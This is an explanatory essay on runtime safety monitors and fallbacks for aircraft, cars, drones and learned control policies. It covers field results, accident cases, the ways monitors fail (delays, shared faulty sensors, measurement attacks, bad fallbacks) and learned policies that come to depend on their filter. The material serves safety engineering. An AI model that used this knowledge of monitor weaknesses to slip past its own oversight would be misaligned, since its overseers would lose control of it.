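Counting a save requires judging what would have happened without the monitor, and experts can disagree. The F-22 has a simpler version of Auto GCAS that uses a fixed minimum altitude set by the pilot instead of following the terrain. The Air Force Safety Center credits it with saving three jets, but Lockheed Martin accepts only one of those saves, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet*.

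In the case they agree on, a disoriented pilot over Alaska had rolled the aircraft to 135 degrees, halfway between on its side and upside down, and was descending at about 600 miles per hour. The software took over and finished the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground. In one of the disputed cases, the software only sounded a warning, and the pilot pulled up at 1,430 feet above the sea. The Safety Center counts this as a save because the pilot had not noticed the descent. Lockheed Martin normally analyses each activation on an F-16, but said it lacked the data to do the same for the F-22s.

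A count of saves also leaves out failures. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal ground collisions, but neither its figures nor Lockheed Martin's include false alarms or the number of equipped aircraft that hit the ground anyway. Futurism reports that in a single year F-16 pilots lost consciousness eight times and the system took over in two of those cases. That is consistent with a monitor that acts only when a collision is imminent, but the comparison is partial because it covers only one cause of crashes.

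False alarms matter so much for such a system because saves are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than saves. Lockheed Martin puts Auto GCAS on more than 600 F-16s. Assuming each flies 200 hours a year, 12 saves in eight to twelve years come to roughly one per 100,000 flying hours. If the system also pulled up needlessly once every 10,000 hours, there would be ten false alarms for every save.

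The US Marine Corps has tested ATAWS, an automatic system for avoiding crashes into the ground, on its older F/A-18 fighters. ATAWS first warns the pilot. If the pilot doesn't react, it levels the wings, pulls up and then returns control. According to The Aviationist, two squadrons made 64 test flights between 2023 and 2025. In 32 flights they tested how the system responds to different dives, in 16 they tried to provoke false alarms over desert and mountains, and in 16 they flew realistic manoeuvres such as low strafing runs. The squadrons report only minor anomalies in the last group and say that the aircraft behaved as the simulator had predicted.

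Even if none of the 16 flights that tested for false alarms produced one, the rule above would still allow a true rate of almost one flight in five. The rate on ordinary flights is probably much lower, because the crews were looking for problems, but these flights alone cannot establish that. Their agreement with the simulator is more valuable because it makes the results of a much larger number of simulated flights more credible.

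Air forces seem satisfied with Auto GCAS. The US Air Force is expanding and upgrading it on the F-16, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026), and Aviation Week reports that the Navy will fit it to two newer aircraft types. This is only indirect evidence that needless takeovers are rare, since frequent ones would probably have made the services less willing to expand its use.

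### What carries over to a learned policy

All of these saves involved human pilots, but some of the evidence should apply to a neural network, because a monitor like this uses the aircraft's motion and the terrain, not the pilot's reasoning. If a network put an F-16 into the same dive at the same speed, the same roll and pull should clear the ground.

However, a policy might need rescuing far more often. In simplified form,

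crashes per hour = d × p

where d is the number of dangerous situations per hour and p is the probability that the monitor and fallback fail to resolve one. Suppose p is one in ten. With pilots who need rescuing once in 100,000 hours, the aircraft would crash once in a million hours. With a policy that needs rescuing every hour, as the software in SOTER's simulation roughly did, it would crash every ten hours. A dozen saves are too few to show that p is small enough for such a policy.

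The aircraft also has to survive after the recovery. In the two F-16 cases that Futurism describes, the pilots woke up during the pull-up and helped with it, although too late to have avoided the ground by themselves, and they then knew that something had gone wrong. A policy with no memory of the rescue might encounter much the same situation as before and repeat the dive. Engineers would need a rule for when to return control or end the flight.

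Auto GCAS also has an unusually simple job, because the ground does not move, the map is available in advance, and pulling up is nearly always a good escape. A drone flying between buildings may have an obstacle above it, and a robot arm holding a full cup has no escape manoeuvre that works as reliably.

### Learned agents on the X-62A

The US Air Force has flown neural networks on a full-size fighter, the X-62A (VISTA), a modified two-seat F-16. The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The first flights with machine-learned agents took place in December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

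Simulated dogfights against a human-flown F-16 followed in 2023. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and later moved on to nose-to-nose attacks.

The agents had several layers of protection:

- **Training.** The team trained and tested the agents to respect the aircraft's limits, avoid the ground and other aircraft, and follow the rules for combat training, according to DefenseScoop (2024).
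- **Automatic safeguards.** The aircraft has what the Air Force Research Laboratory calls a safety trip system. An official involved in the tests credits it with letting the team change an agent and fly it again within hours.
- **Safety pilots.** Pilots on board could disconnect the agent independently of its software.

Kohler reports that the safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that they never had to during the programme's 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* places all 21 before the dogfights, so the total number of test flights may be higher. According to Breaking Defense (2024), DARPA said in a video that the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight.

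This is an impressive start, but Kohler does not say how often the automatic safeguards intervened, so it's hard to tell how much of the safety came from them and how much from the agents. Even if the agents had stayed the same, the true rate of human takeovers could still be as high as about one in seven flights after 21 flights without one. The team also made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over the course of those flights, so the later flights tested different software.

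*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) describes another planned test with these layers, in which a neural network would fly an aircraft as the wingman of another. The plan relies on runtime assurance to prevent collisions, with a human pilot as the last safeguard. The test boundaries leave the pilot enough space to recover the aircraft if the automatic protection fails.

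### The Guardrails flights

Guardrails, a well-documented safeguard for the X-62A, adapts the mixing filter from the racing-drone geofence (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026, *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*). Its backup manoeuvre is a level 180-degree turn.

Singletary and colleagues made five flights in September 2024, in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break the limits the filter enforced. The first tests limited the force on the aircraft, and later ones added a minimum and maximum altitude and a geofence. In the hardest tests, the filter had to enforce several of these limits at once, in one case for ten minutes. They report success at all 14 test points.

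The aircraft exceeded the force limit by fractions of a g. The filter capped the command at 4 g, but the aircraft overshot the command because the model of its controls was too simple. When the pilot kept pushing towards the minimum altitude, the aircraft bobbed gently up and down as the filter took control and gave it back. The filter also intervened earlier than necessary near that altitude, and in some tests the aircraft quickly lost speed, which Guardrails did not control. None of this caused an accident, but the tests were successful only in the sense that the aircraft stayed close to its limits.

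Singletary and colleagues present Guardrails as a system for both human pilots and AI, but these flights involved only a human pilot. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) reports an earlier simulation with a learned controller. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) steered a detailed model of the X-62A towards another aircraft, and a safety filter supplied the evasive manoeuvre.

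Testing these systems in flight is expensive. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that X-62A tests take too much money and time for plans to field over a thousand uncrewed combat aircraft. It also reports that a team trained a new type of network for live flight within six months, so developers may produce agents faster than they can test them in flight.

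In canyon flights by Hadjiloizou and colleagues in 2026, a monitor overrode a learned policy on a real drone. But the team made only ten flights, and the monitor ran on a separate computer.

### The missing measures

The table compares the main results. A dash means that the accounts above give no figure.

| System | In control | Testing or use | Takeovers | False alarms | Cost to the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
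| SOTER | Untrusted software | 104 simulated hours | 109 | – | 40% more time on a short course |
| Auto GCAS | Human pilots | Over 600 F-16s, in service since 2014 | 12 saves, total unknown | – | – |
| ATAWS | Human pilots | 64 test flights | – | –, despite 16 flights looking for them | – |
| Guardrails | Human pilot | 5 test flights | Provoked on purpose | – | – |
| X-62A dogfighting agents | Learned agents | 21 test flights | None by safety pilots, automatic ones unknown | – | – |

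The false alarm column is empty because false alarms are hard to identify. Once a monitor has intervened, nobody can observe what the policy would have done next. One solution is to run the monitor without control over the machine and record when it would have intervened. If the flight continues safely, the alarm was probably false. This works only where a safety pilot or a soft landing makes a failure acceptable, so riskier cases need a simulator.

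Takeovers per hour would be easy to publish, since the monitor's software can log them. But the rate means little without a description of the flight conditions, because the same monitor could intervene once a week over open fields and once a minute in a forest.

Tests also need to measure how much the monitor hinders the task, because a drone that lands at every alarm may never crash but may deliver few parcels. A team could fly the same missions with and without the monitor and report the share completed and the extra time.

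## How do monitors and fallbacks fail?

Few teams publish how often their monitors fail, so most of the evidence comes from individual experiments and accident investigations. A robot with a learned policy could fail in the same ways as the systems in the accidents below, though none of those accidents is a clean test of a monitor for a learned policy.

### Acting too late

A correct decision is useless if it comes too late, as the crashes in SOTER's simulations showed. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, show how to calculate what a delay costs. Their monitor protects a self-driving car whose neural networks may overlook an obstacle. It searches the lidar data with a simpler algorithm and brakes if it finds something in the way that the networks missed. The highest speed at which this is sure to work is

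v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

where a is the car's braking deceleration, L is the longest delay and D is the distance available for stopping. At this speed, the distance the car covers during the delay (vL) and its braking distance (v²/2a) add up to exactly D. With a deceleration of 7.5 metres per second squared and a delay of 10 milliseconds, the team calculated a limit of 17.71 metres per second, or 64 kilometres per hour. Those numbers imply that D is about 21 metres.

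The assumed delay was too short. When the team timed the software, detecting obstacles took up to 38 milliseconds and deciding how to respond took up to 10 more, although the two averages add up to less than 8. With the longest times, the safe speed drops to 17.4 metres per second. The measurements also exclude time spent waiting for data. If the lidar delivers a scan every 100 milliseconds, like the one on Nesti and colleagues' rover, an obstacle may come into range just after a scan and go undetected until the next one, which lowers the safe speed to 16.7 metres per second.

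The error is fairly small here because braking accounts for most of the car's stopping distance. It could be serious for a faster machine in a tighter space. A racing drone at 28 metres per second would cover more than 4 metres in the same 148 milliseconds.

Engineers can avoid this by basing the calculation on the longest possible delay and reserving enough processor time that no actual delay is longer. The machine then has to move more slowly or the monitor has to intervene earlier, and much of the reserved time goes unused. Reserved time does not help if the monitor itself crashes. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects a machine only from faults in the complex controller, and only if the monitor and fallback run correctly. Restarting the computer can bring them back, but the machine has to remain recoverable until they are running again.

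### Sharing a wrong measurement

A monitor that responds in time will still approve a dangerous command if it relies on the same wrong measurement as the policy. On 16 December 2024, two Amazon MK30 delivery drones crashed within four minutes of each other at the company's test range in Oregon because of a wrong measurement that nothing on board overruled. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), faulty lidar readings had made the software register a landing. The drones then cut power to their propellers, which would have been correct on the ground, but one was at 217 feet and the other at 183.

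The previous model, the MK27, also had two metal prongs underneath that were pushed in on landing. Its software confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed, so a wrong lidar reading alone could not have confirmed one. Amazon removed the prongs from the MK30. Three people familiar with the matter thought such a backup sensor might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called that account misleading and said it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors.

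Claims Journal also reports that a software update had made the lidar more prone to errors in rain. But the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no rain in the area that day, according to FLYING's account of its final report, *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the official probable cause, a wrong altitude indication resulting from the update. A second copy of the same sensor and software therefore looks like poor protection, since two complete drones had just made the same mistake. A different kind of sensor is safer, but it adds weight, cost and another part that can break. Two identical prongs could also fail together, for example if mud jams both.

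Perception Simplex keeps the same lidar but interprets its data with a different algorithm. Bansal and colleagues chose this approach after looking at four fatal crashes of cars under automated control. In all four, the system had missed or disregarded something in the car's path. A monitor that took its list of obstacles from the same neural networks would have missed it too.

Their algorithm separates the ground from whatever stands on it and groups the remaining points into obstacles. It doesn't try to recognise them. The team proved that it detects an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

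y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Distant obstacles therefore have to be taller. The team then tried it on 16 clear-weather recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars, with 7,565 obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison confirmed 7,402 detections. The team inspected the other 163 by hand and counted them all as detected too, mostly because the reference labels were larger than the real obstacles. That is a strong result, although the people judging the doubtful cases had designed the system.

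In simulation, an obstacle was deleted from the networks' output, leaving the monitor to respond to it. Below the speed limit, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the first moment. The monitor only covers mistakes in interpreting the lidar data. If the lidar itself returns false distances, both the networks and the monitor receive them.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) proves for mobile phone networks that an attacker who controls enough measurements can make a safe and an unsafe situation look identical. Any monitor that relies on those measurements must therefore either miss the danger or raise a false alarm, however much computing power it has.

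### Wrong assumptions about the machine

Even with perfect measurements, a monitor makes wrong decisions if its model of the machine is wrong. Weaker braking, for example, lowers the car's safe speed much more than a few milliseconds of delay. Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared instead of 7.5, which reduces its safe speed to 14.5 metres per second. If the monitor still assumes a dry road and lets the car drive at 17.7 metres per second, the car will hit the obstacle at about 10 metres per second, even though the monitor detects the obstacle and brakes on time.

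Fog could have a similar effect by shortening the lidar's range. The simulated lidar reaches 100 metres, but judging by the numbers, the monitor is sure to detect the back of an ordinary car only within about 21 metres. If fog halved that distance, the safe speed would fall to 12.5 metres per second. Bansal and colleagues note that the limit can take current conditions into account, which requires measuring them reliably. When they ran the simulation above the limit, the monitored car had more collisions than one that braked immediately.

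Real machines also differ from their models in ways nobody has put into the equations, as Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot did when it broke its proved limit. The strength of the motors is a common omission. A simple fallback like the pendulum's responds to a larger error with a stronger command. At some point, the motors reach their limit and the fallback's proof no longer applies. *Learning When to Act* (2026) deals with this by making the monitor intervene early. If the fallback commands K units of force per radian of tilt and the motors can deliver at most u_max, they reach their limit at a tilt of

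θ_sat = u_max / K

The monitor predicts the tilt one step ahead and switches to the fallback when the prediction reaches a threshold set strictly below θ_sat, the tilt at which the fallback commands the motor's maximum force. In a made-up example, if the motor can push with at most 10 newtons and the fallback commands 50 newtons per radian of tilt, θ_sat is 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, and the engineer might set the threshold at 9 degrees.

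The policy must then give up control in some states from which the fallback could probably have recovered. The margin may also be too small. The fallback's formula normally includes speed as well as tilt, so if the pole is falling fast, the motor could reach its limit at an angle smaller than θ_sat.

### Hazards missing from the rules

A monitor enforces only the rules that engineers have given it. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk (NTSB, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, 2019). NTSB investigators found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*.

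In the deadly Uber self-driving car crash, the software kept changing its classification of the pedestrian. Each time, it treated her as a new object and lost her earlier path, so it could not predict that she would cross in front of the car, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*.

Bansal and colleagues argue that a car can avoid obstacles without identifying them, as long as it detects which parts of the road they occupy. However, a monitor that ignores object types may brake for harmless things, and it cannot use an object's type to predict how it will move. Their guarantee covers only obstacles that are standing still or moving away, so it does not cover a pedestrian crossing the road.

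Perception Simplex's monitor is also designed to respond only to obstacles the policy has missed, so it does not brake if the policy detects a deer and drives into it anyway. Bansal and colleagues argue that hitting the deer may be better than swerving into another vehicle, and that the monitor cannot compare the two. This is reasonable if the planner is competent, but it leaves the car unprotected when the policy detects an obstacle and plans badly.

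Hazards can also appear after the last check. On 1 October 2025, two more MK30 drones hit the same crane near Tolleson, Arizona. Amazon's ground crews scanned the area for obstacles twice a day, and that morning's scan, at about 06:58, found none. Workers raised the crane between 07:30 and 08:00. According to the NTSB's factual record, as republished by NTSB Reports (2025), the first drone struck it at about 09:49. The second left the delivery centre at 09:56 and hit the crane about two minutes later.

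More frequent scans would need more staff and still leave gaps, since raising this crane took at most half an hour. Grounding the other drones on the route as soon as one stopped reporting would probably have saved the second drone, but would also have cancelled some deliveries whenever a radio failed. The planned altitude of about 200 feet also left almost no margin above the crane, which reached about 197 feet.

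Some missing rules concern the task rather than collisions. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) studied commands that keep a car safe for now but make its mission impossible, such as skipping a required checkpoint or taking a route that uses up the remaining fuel. They inserted such faults into the planner's commands in a driving simulator. Their monitor simulates the next H steps and accepts a command only if the car would stay safe throughout and could still complete its mission. Each row of the table covers 108 runs.

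| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Restricted-zone violations | Fallback activations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 31% | 0 |
| Simplex, vehicle safety only | 44% | 0% | 31% | 1.4 |
| Prediction, vehicle safety only | 48% | 0% | 31% | 2.8 |
| Mission rules, present state only | 44% | 41% | 29% | 30.3 |
| Prediction, vehicle safety and mission rules | 73% | 59% | 15% | 5.4 |

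As expected, the monitors without mission rules detected no mission faults. The monitor that checked only the present state had those rules and detected many violations, but the car completed no more missions than without a monitor because it was often too late to recover. The car completed more missions when the monitor predicted violations, just as prediction helps prevent collisions.

The planner in these tests followed fixed rules. A smaller test used a learned driving policy, with 36 runs per design. The success rate was 28% without a monitor, 25% with a monitor for vehicle safety only, and 75% with the combined monitor.

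The new monitor has to look far enough ahead. When it looked only one or two steps ahead, the car completed just over half of its missions, compared with 72% at four steps and 73% at six or eight. Looking further ahead might also cause more needless interventions. In runs without faults, the monitor rejected 1% of good commands at one step, 8% at four and 11% at six, but only 2% at eight. The success rates in the runs without faults are all multiples of one sixth, so there were probably only six runs per setting, which is too few to establish a trend. The monitor took only 0.08 milliseconds per step in Python, but the simulator is much simpler than a real road.

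### Switching back and forth

Frequent switching between controllers can destabilise a machine even if each controller is stable on its own. For example, suppose a drone has two controllers that return it to a hover point. For every metre of displacement, the gentle one accelerates the drone towards the point at 1 metre per second squared, and the stiff one at 4. With a little air resistance, the drone would settle under either controller.

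Suppose the drone starts 1 metre away, and the stiff controller flies it whenever it is approaching the point and the gentle one whenever it is moving away. Ignoring air resistance, the drone is moving at 2 metres per second when it reaches the point, and the gentle controller needs 2 metres to stop it. The next swing takes the drone 4 metres out, and the one after that 8. A real monitor would rarely switch at exactly the worst moments, but proving each controller stable by itself does not rule out such growing swings.

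Small disturbances can also cause rapid switching near the boundary of the safe set. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (2013) examines a fallback that keeps the state moving along this boundary. The monitor would not switch back and forth if arithmetic were exact, but with a computer's rounding errors, a disturbance can make both the choice of controller and the command flip as fast as the disturbance changes. Each flip could jolt the motors on a real machine. The bobbing in the Guardrails flights was a mild form of this switching.

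One remedy is to blend the two commands, as the racing drone's geofence does. This removes the jump and reduces switching, but the fallback starts to interfere earlier. Blending can also fail when the two controllers steer around an obstacle on different sides, because the average of a left turn and a right turn is straight ahead. The fallback must therefore have full control before it is too late to turn.

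Another remedy is a latched monitor, which leaves the fallback in charge once it has intervened. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* describes this as one of three types of monitor, along with switching and filtering. Latching prevents repeated switching, but a single false alarm may end the mission. Requiring a minimum time between switches is a compromise.

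In Tsai and Hariri's results, a monitor that checked the present state switched to the fallback about 30 times per run. A predictive monitor did so 17 times when it looked one step ahead and 5 times when it looked four steps ahead, and more missions were completed with the longer look-ahead. These counts do not prove that frequent switching did harm, because a short look-ahead also makes the monitor react late.

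*Safe and Efficient Switching Mechanism Design for Uncertified Linear Controller* (2022) measures performance with a standard cost that adds up squared errors and control effort. It proves that its switching rule keeps this cost bounded even if the learned controller would destabilise the system by itself, and it calculates the most that switching can add to the cost. Such a bound is useful for the chemical plant simulated in the paper, but it does not guarantee that a drone will stay clear of a wall.

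### Fallbacks that make things worse

A fallback that is safe in most situations may be dangerous in the one where the monitor activates it. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a car struck a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless Cruise taxi, which ran her over and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), the taxi's software then classified the accident as a side-impact collision and started to pull over, a manoeuvre meant to improve safety. The woman was still trapped underneath, and the taxi dragged her 20 feet, injuring her badly.

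Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes a crash in which the car kept moving after hitting a woman instead of making an emergency stop. The engineering consultancy Exponent found that it did so because its software failed to detect where she was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own location. Pulling over makes sense after a minor side impact because it clears the road, but a fallback that requires a correct diagnosis can fail for the same reasons as the system it replaces.

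A simpler rule would be for the car to stay stopped after any contact with a person until someone has checked the scene. That would require less diagnosis, but stopped taxis could block traffic or ambulances, and a car stopped in a fast lane is itself in danger.

Landing is a similar default for drones. In July 2023, a technical fault interrupted a show of 500 drones in Melbourne, and as many as 440 tried to make emergency landings in the Yarra River. Almost 350 were lost, according to *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance*, a white paper from TII, a research institute in Abu Dhabi. TII treats this as a failure of the drones' safeguards, but whether a fallback is safe depends on what it is supposed to protect. Although the incident was expensive, nobody was hurt, and a river may be a better place for falling drones than a crowded bank.

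Amazon's MK30 drone has a more selective fallback that, after serious problems, switches to vertical flight and uses the drone's sensors to look for a clear landing spot. In November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable as it left a customer's garden in Waco, Texas. It landed with damaged propellers and injured nobody, FLYING reports. But choosing a spot takes time that a failing drone may not have and makes the fallback depend on the drone's perception.

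The fallback was also a weak point in Tsai and Hariri's tests. It kept the car in its lane and slowed it down. The monitor had activated the fallback in all 30 failed runs they analysed, but in 24 of them the car still broke a vehicle safety limit, such as the minimum distance to other traffic. Tsai and Hariri conclude that the fallback limits their system more than fault detection does. This is plausible, since slowing down does little to help a car that has fallen behind schedule. But in nine of the failed runs, the monitor detected the mission fault late or not at all, so a better fallback would probably not have prevented all 30 failures. Tsai and Hariri recommend replanning the mission, which would make the fallback more capable but also harder to verify.

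### Needless interventions and the people who prevent them

Wider safety margins usually make a monitor intervene more often when nothing is wrong, which gives people a reason to weaken it. Uber's engineers had added a feature called action suppression to keep their car from braking hard in response to false alarms. When the software detected an emergency, it held back any planned braking for one second while it alerted the human driver, according to IEEE Spectrum. Uber had also disabled the car's Volvo automatic braking system, because that system's radar could have interfered with Uber's sensors.

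The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact in Tempe, WNYC reports. If the car was still travelling at 45 miles per hour, the speed the NTSB gives for its approach, it was 24 metres from the woman. Braking immediately at the deceleration that Bansal and colleagues assume for their car, it would have needed 27 metres to stop, so it would still have hit her, but at about 15 miles per hour. With the one-second delay, it would have hit her at more than 41 miles per hour. This calculation is rough, because brakes take time to build up force and the woman was moving. The remaining safeguard was the driver, who had been watching a television programme, according to the police.

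Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) write in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that existing runtime assurance methods are well known for being overly conservative, and that some can in principle still allow safety violations. They use reinforcement learning to search for a switching rule that keeps the machine safe while letting the experimental controller run for longer.

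A monitor can also intervene unnecessarily when it lacks information. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a car whose neural network missed a harmless obstacle in a neighbouring lane. The car completed all ten runs with the network alone, but only one with the original Perception Simplex monitor. That monitor had no information about where the lanes were, so it braked the car to a stop in the other nine.

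The new version takes the lane boundaries from the network. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, eases off the accelerator for one in the next lane, and ignores anything further away. With this version, the car completed seven of ten runs, in about 15 seconds each, compared with 10.5 seconds without a monitor. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without a monitor and in none with either version of the monitor.

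The team also tried giving the planner information about the obstacle, so that it could find another route before the monitor had to brake. In a different simulator, with a planner that could use this information, the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

Using the network's lane boundaries breaks the usual rule that a monitor must not rely on unverified software. Bansal and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds because it only ever covered faults in obstacle detection. If lane detection also fails, neither version guarantees anything.

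That is true of the theorem, but the car loses some protection in practice. The original monitor would brake for a missed obstacle wherever the network put the lane boundaries. If the network wrongly places that obstacle in the next lane, the new monitor only eases off the accelerator, and the car may hit it. Both outputs come from one network using the same camera and lidar, so a single fault could plausibly corrupt both. The tests assumed correct lane boundaries, so they do not measure how often this would happen.

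## What changes when a policy is trained with its monitor switched on?

Most teams so far have added their monitor to an existing controller. Such a controller may keep issuing commands that the monitor rejects, because nothing in its design discourages them. Engineers can instead leave the monitor on during training, so that the policy learns to work with the overrides. The policy may then depend on those overrides to operate safely.

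### What an override does to the training data

In reinforcement learning, the policy issues a command and the training software records it along with the reward that follows. An algorithm then makes the policy more likely to repeat commands that earned high rewards. An override complicates this because the motors don't carry out the command that the policy chose.

Suppose Crenshaw's car is learning to drive and a crash costs 100 points. The policy accelerates towards the wall, the monitor brakes instead, and the car stops safely. The software could record this event in three ways:

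| Recorded command | Recorded reward | What the policy can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0 | Accelerating here is as good as braking |
| Accelerate | −1, as a penalty for the override | Braking here is better than accelerating |
| Brake | 0 | Braking here is safe, but nothing about accelerating |

With the top version, the policy might drive straight into the wall once the monitor is off. Recording the corrected command might prevent this, but it doesn't suit every algorithm. On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), improve a policy using commands that the policy itself chose. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) point out in *Safety Filtering While Training* that these algorithms therefore need the original command even when the motors received another one. Off-policy algorithms, such as soft actor-critic (SAC), can also learn from commands that came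 from elsewhere.

The lack of crashes during training need not matter if the monitor will always stay on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect safety filter does not reduce performance in the long run, as long as the same filter stays on after training. A perfect filter changes a command only if the command could take the machine out of the largest possible safe set. The best safe policy never triggers such a filter, so training can still find it. Since every filtered command is safe, no filtered policy can do better than the best safe one. The proof also assumes that training runs start in the safe set and that neither the filter nor the environment changes over time.

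The theorem does not cover the policy running without the filter. With the filter on, accelerating and braking at the wall have the same result, so an optimal policy may do either. Real filters are also rarely perfect. *FAITH* (2026) trains a policy through a learned filter and keeps the filter afterwards, but warns that its version of the theorem does not guarantee anything about the deployed controller, because the learned filter is an approximation.

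### 880 policies, tested with and without the monitor

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) measured how often policies come to depend on a monitor in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They had tried to reproduce earlier comparisons between safe and ordinary reinforcement learning, and found that nearly all the claimed advantages disappeared under equal conditions. They then trained 880 policies, using ten random seeds for each of 88 set-ups, and tested each policy 100 times with the monitor on and 100 times with it off.

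The policies had to balance a simulated pendulum or dock a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. The spacecraft started 100 to 150 metres from its target and had to come within 20 metres at no more than 0.2 metres per second. The monitor enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer, from about 0.5 metres per second at 150 metres.

On the pendulum, PPO policies trained with a monitor balanced the pole in every test, even with the monitor off, unless they had learned from corrected commands. On the harder docking task, PPO policies trained with one type of Simplex monitor and no penalty docked in 92% of two-dimensional tests with the monitor on and only 34% with it off. A penalty for each intervention narrowed the gap, to 73% with the monitor on and 46% with it off. In three dimensions, policies trained with the penalty did about as well without the monitor (92%) as with it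 (89%). Hamilton and colleagues conclude that training with a monitor always risks dependence on it, that a penalty makes dependence less likely, and that the random seed often determines the outcome.

The study judged dependence by whether the reward and success rate fell when the monitor was turned off. This test can miss a policy that becomes less safe while its reward and success rate hold steady. The table shows average results for two-dimensional docking with PPO and a different Simplex monitor, which uses a safe region defined in advance. The monitor was off in these tests.

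| Training | Docked | Steps that broke a safety limit |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor, no penalty | 47% | 132 of 261 |
| No monitor, penalty for breaking a limit | 68% | 1.1 of 759 |
| Monitor, no penalty | 83% | 155 of 230 |
| Monitor, penalty for interventions | 89% | 1.2 of 703 |
| Monitor, corrected commands recorded | 0% | 18 of 18 |

The policies trained with a monitor and no penalty docked almost as often without the monitor as with it (83% against 85%), so they were independent of it by the team's criterion. But they were speeding about two-thirds of the time. Policies trained with neither a monitor nor a penalty also broke the limits in half of their steps, so the monitor was not the cause. Without a penalty, the reward does not discourage speeding. This supports the team's view that a good reward matters more than a monitor during training. The monitor still helped in this task, since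 policies trained with both a penalty and a monitor docked more often than those trained with a penalty alone.

Recording corrected commands worked badly with PPO. On the pendulum, PPO policies trained this way kept the pole up for all 200 steps with the monitor on, but for an average of only 65 with it off. SAC learned the pendulum task from corrected commands without trouble. SAC rarely docked the spacecraft under any of the five training methods in the table, but the task's designers chose the rewards with PPO in mind, so the docking results don't show which algorithm works better with a monitor.

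Training without a monitor and penalising the policy for breaking limits was the most reliable method across all tasks. Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a monitor with a penalty when the training itself has to be safe, for example on a real machine.

### A later test on a small drone

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues asked much the same question about a different machine and filter. Their filter plans ahead and checks that the drone can still reach a safe set of states. They used PPO to train policies to fly a simulated Crazyflie along a figure of eight that runs slightly outside the permitted area. When they trained with the filter, they also started each run from a safe state and penalized the policy in proportion to the square of each correction. The table gives average scores out of 250 for following the path.

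| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 200 | 222 |
| Filter, penalty weight 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| Filter, penalty weight 1 | 214 | 31 |
| Filter, penalty weight 10 | 211 | 211 |
| Filter, penalty weight 100 | 202 | 202 |

Policies trained with a small penalty became almost completely dependent on the filter, while those trained with a large one had the same average score with the filter on or off. However, the score does not count broken limits. Every type of policy broke the limits with the filter off, and none did with it on.

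The team also flew a real Crazyflie with the filter on, five times for each type of policy. The best type trained with the filter scored 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for one trained with neither the filter nor a penalty for breaking limits. But one trained with only the penalty scored 312, so most of the improvement did not require the filter during training. The clearer benefit was safer training. In simulation, policies trained with the filter broke limits in 0.2% of training steps, compared with at least 67% for those trained without it.

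### Retraining after a takeover

Neural Simplex keeps the monitor and uses its takeovers as lessons. In the version that Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, describe, a takeover goes as follows:

1. The policy proposes a command that would take the machine out of the recoverable region, so the monitor switches to the fallback.
2. While the fallback is in control, the policy keeps proposing commands that never reach the motors.
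3. The software simulates what each proposed command would have done one step later. It gives a large penalty to any that would have been unrecoverable, and updates the policy.
4. The monitor returns control once the machine is far enough from the switching boundary. In another version, it waits until a simulation shows that the policy would not trigger another takeover soon.

The policy thus learns what its bad commands would have led to, without the machine carrying them out.

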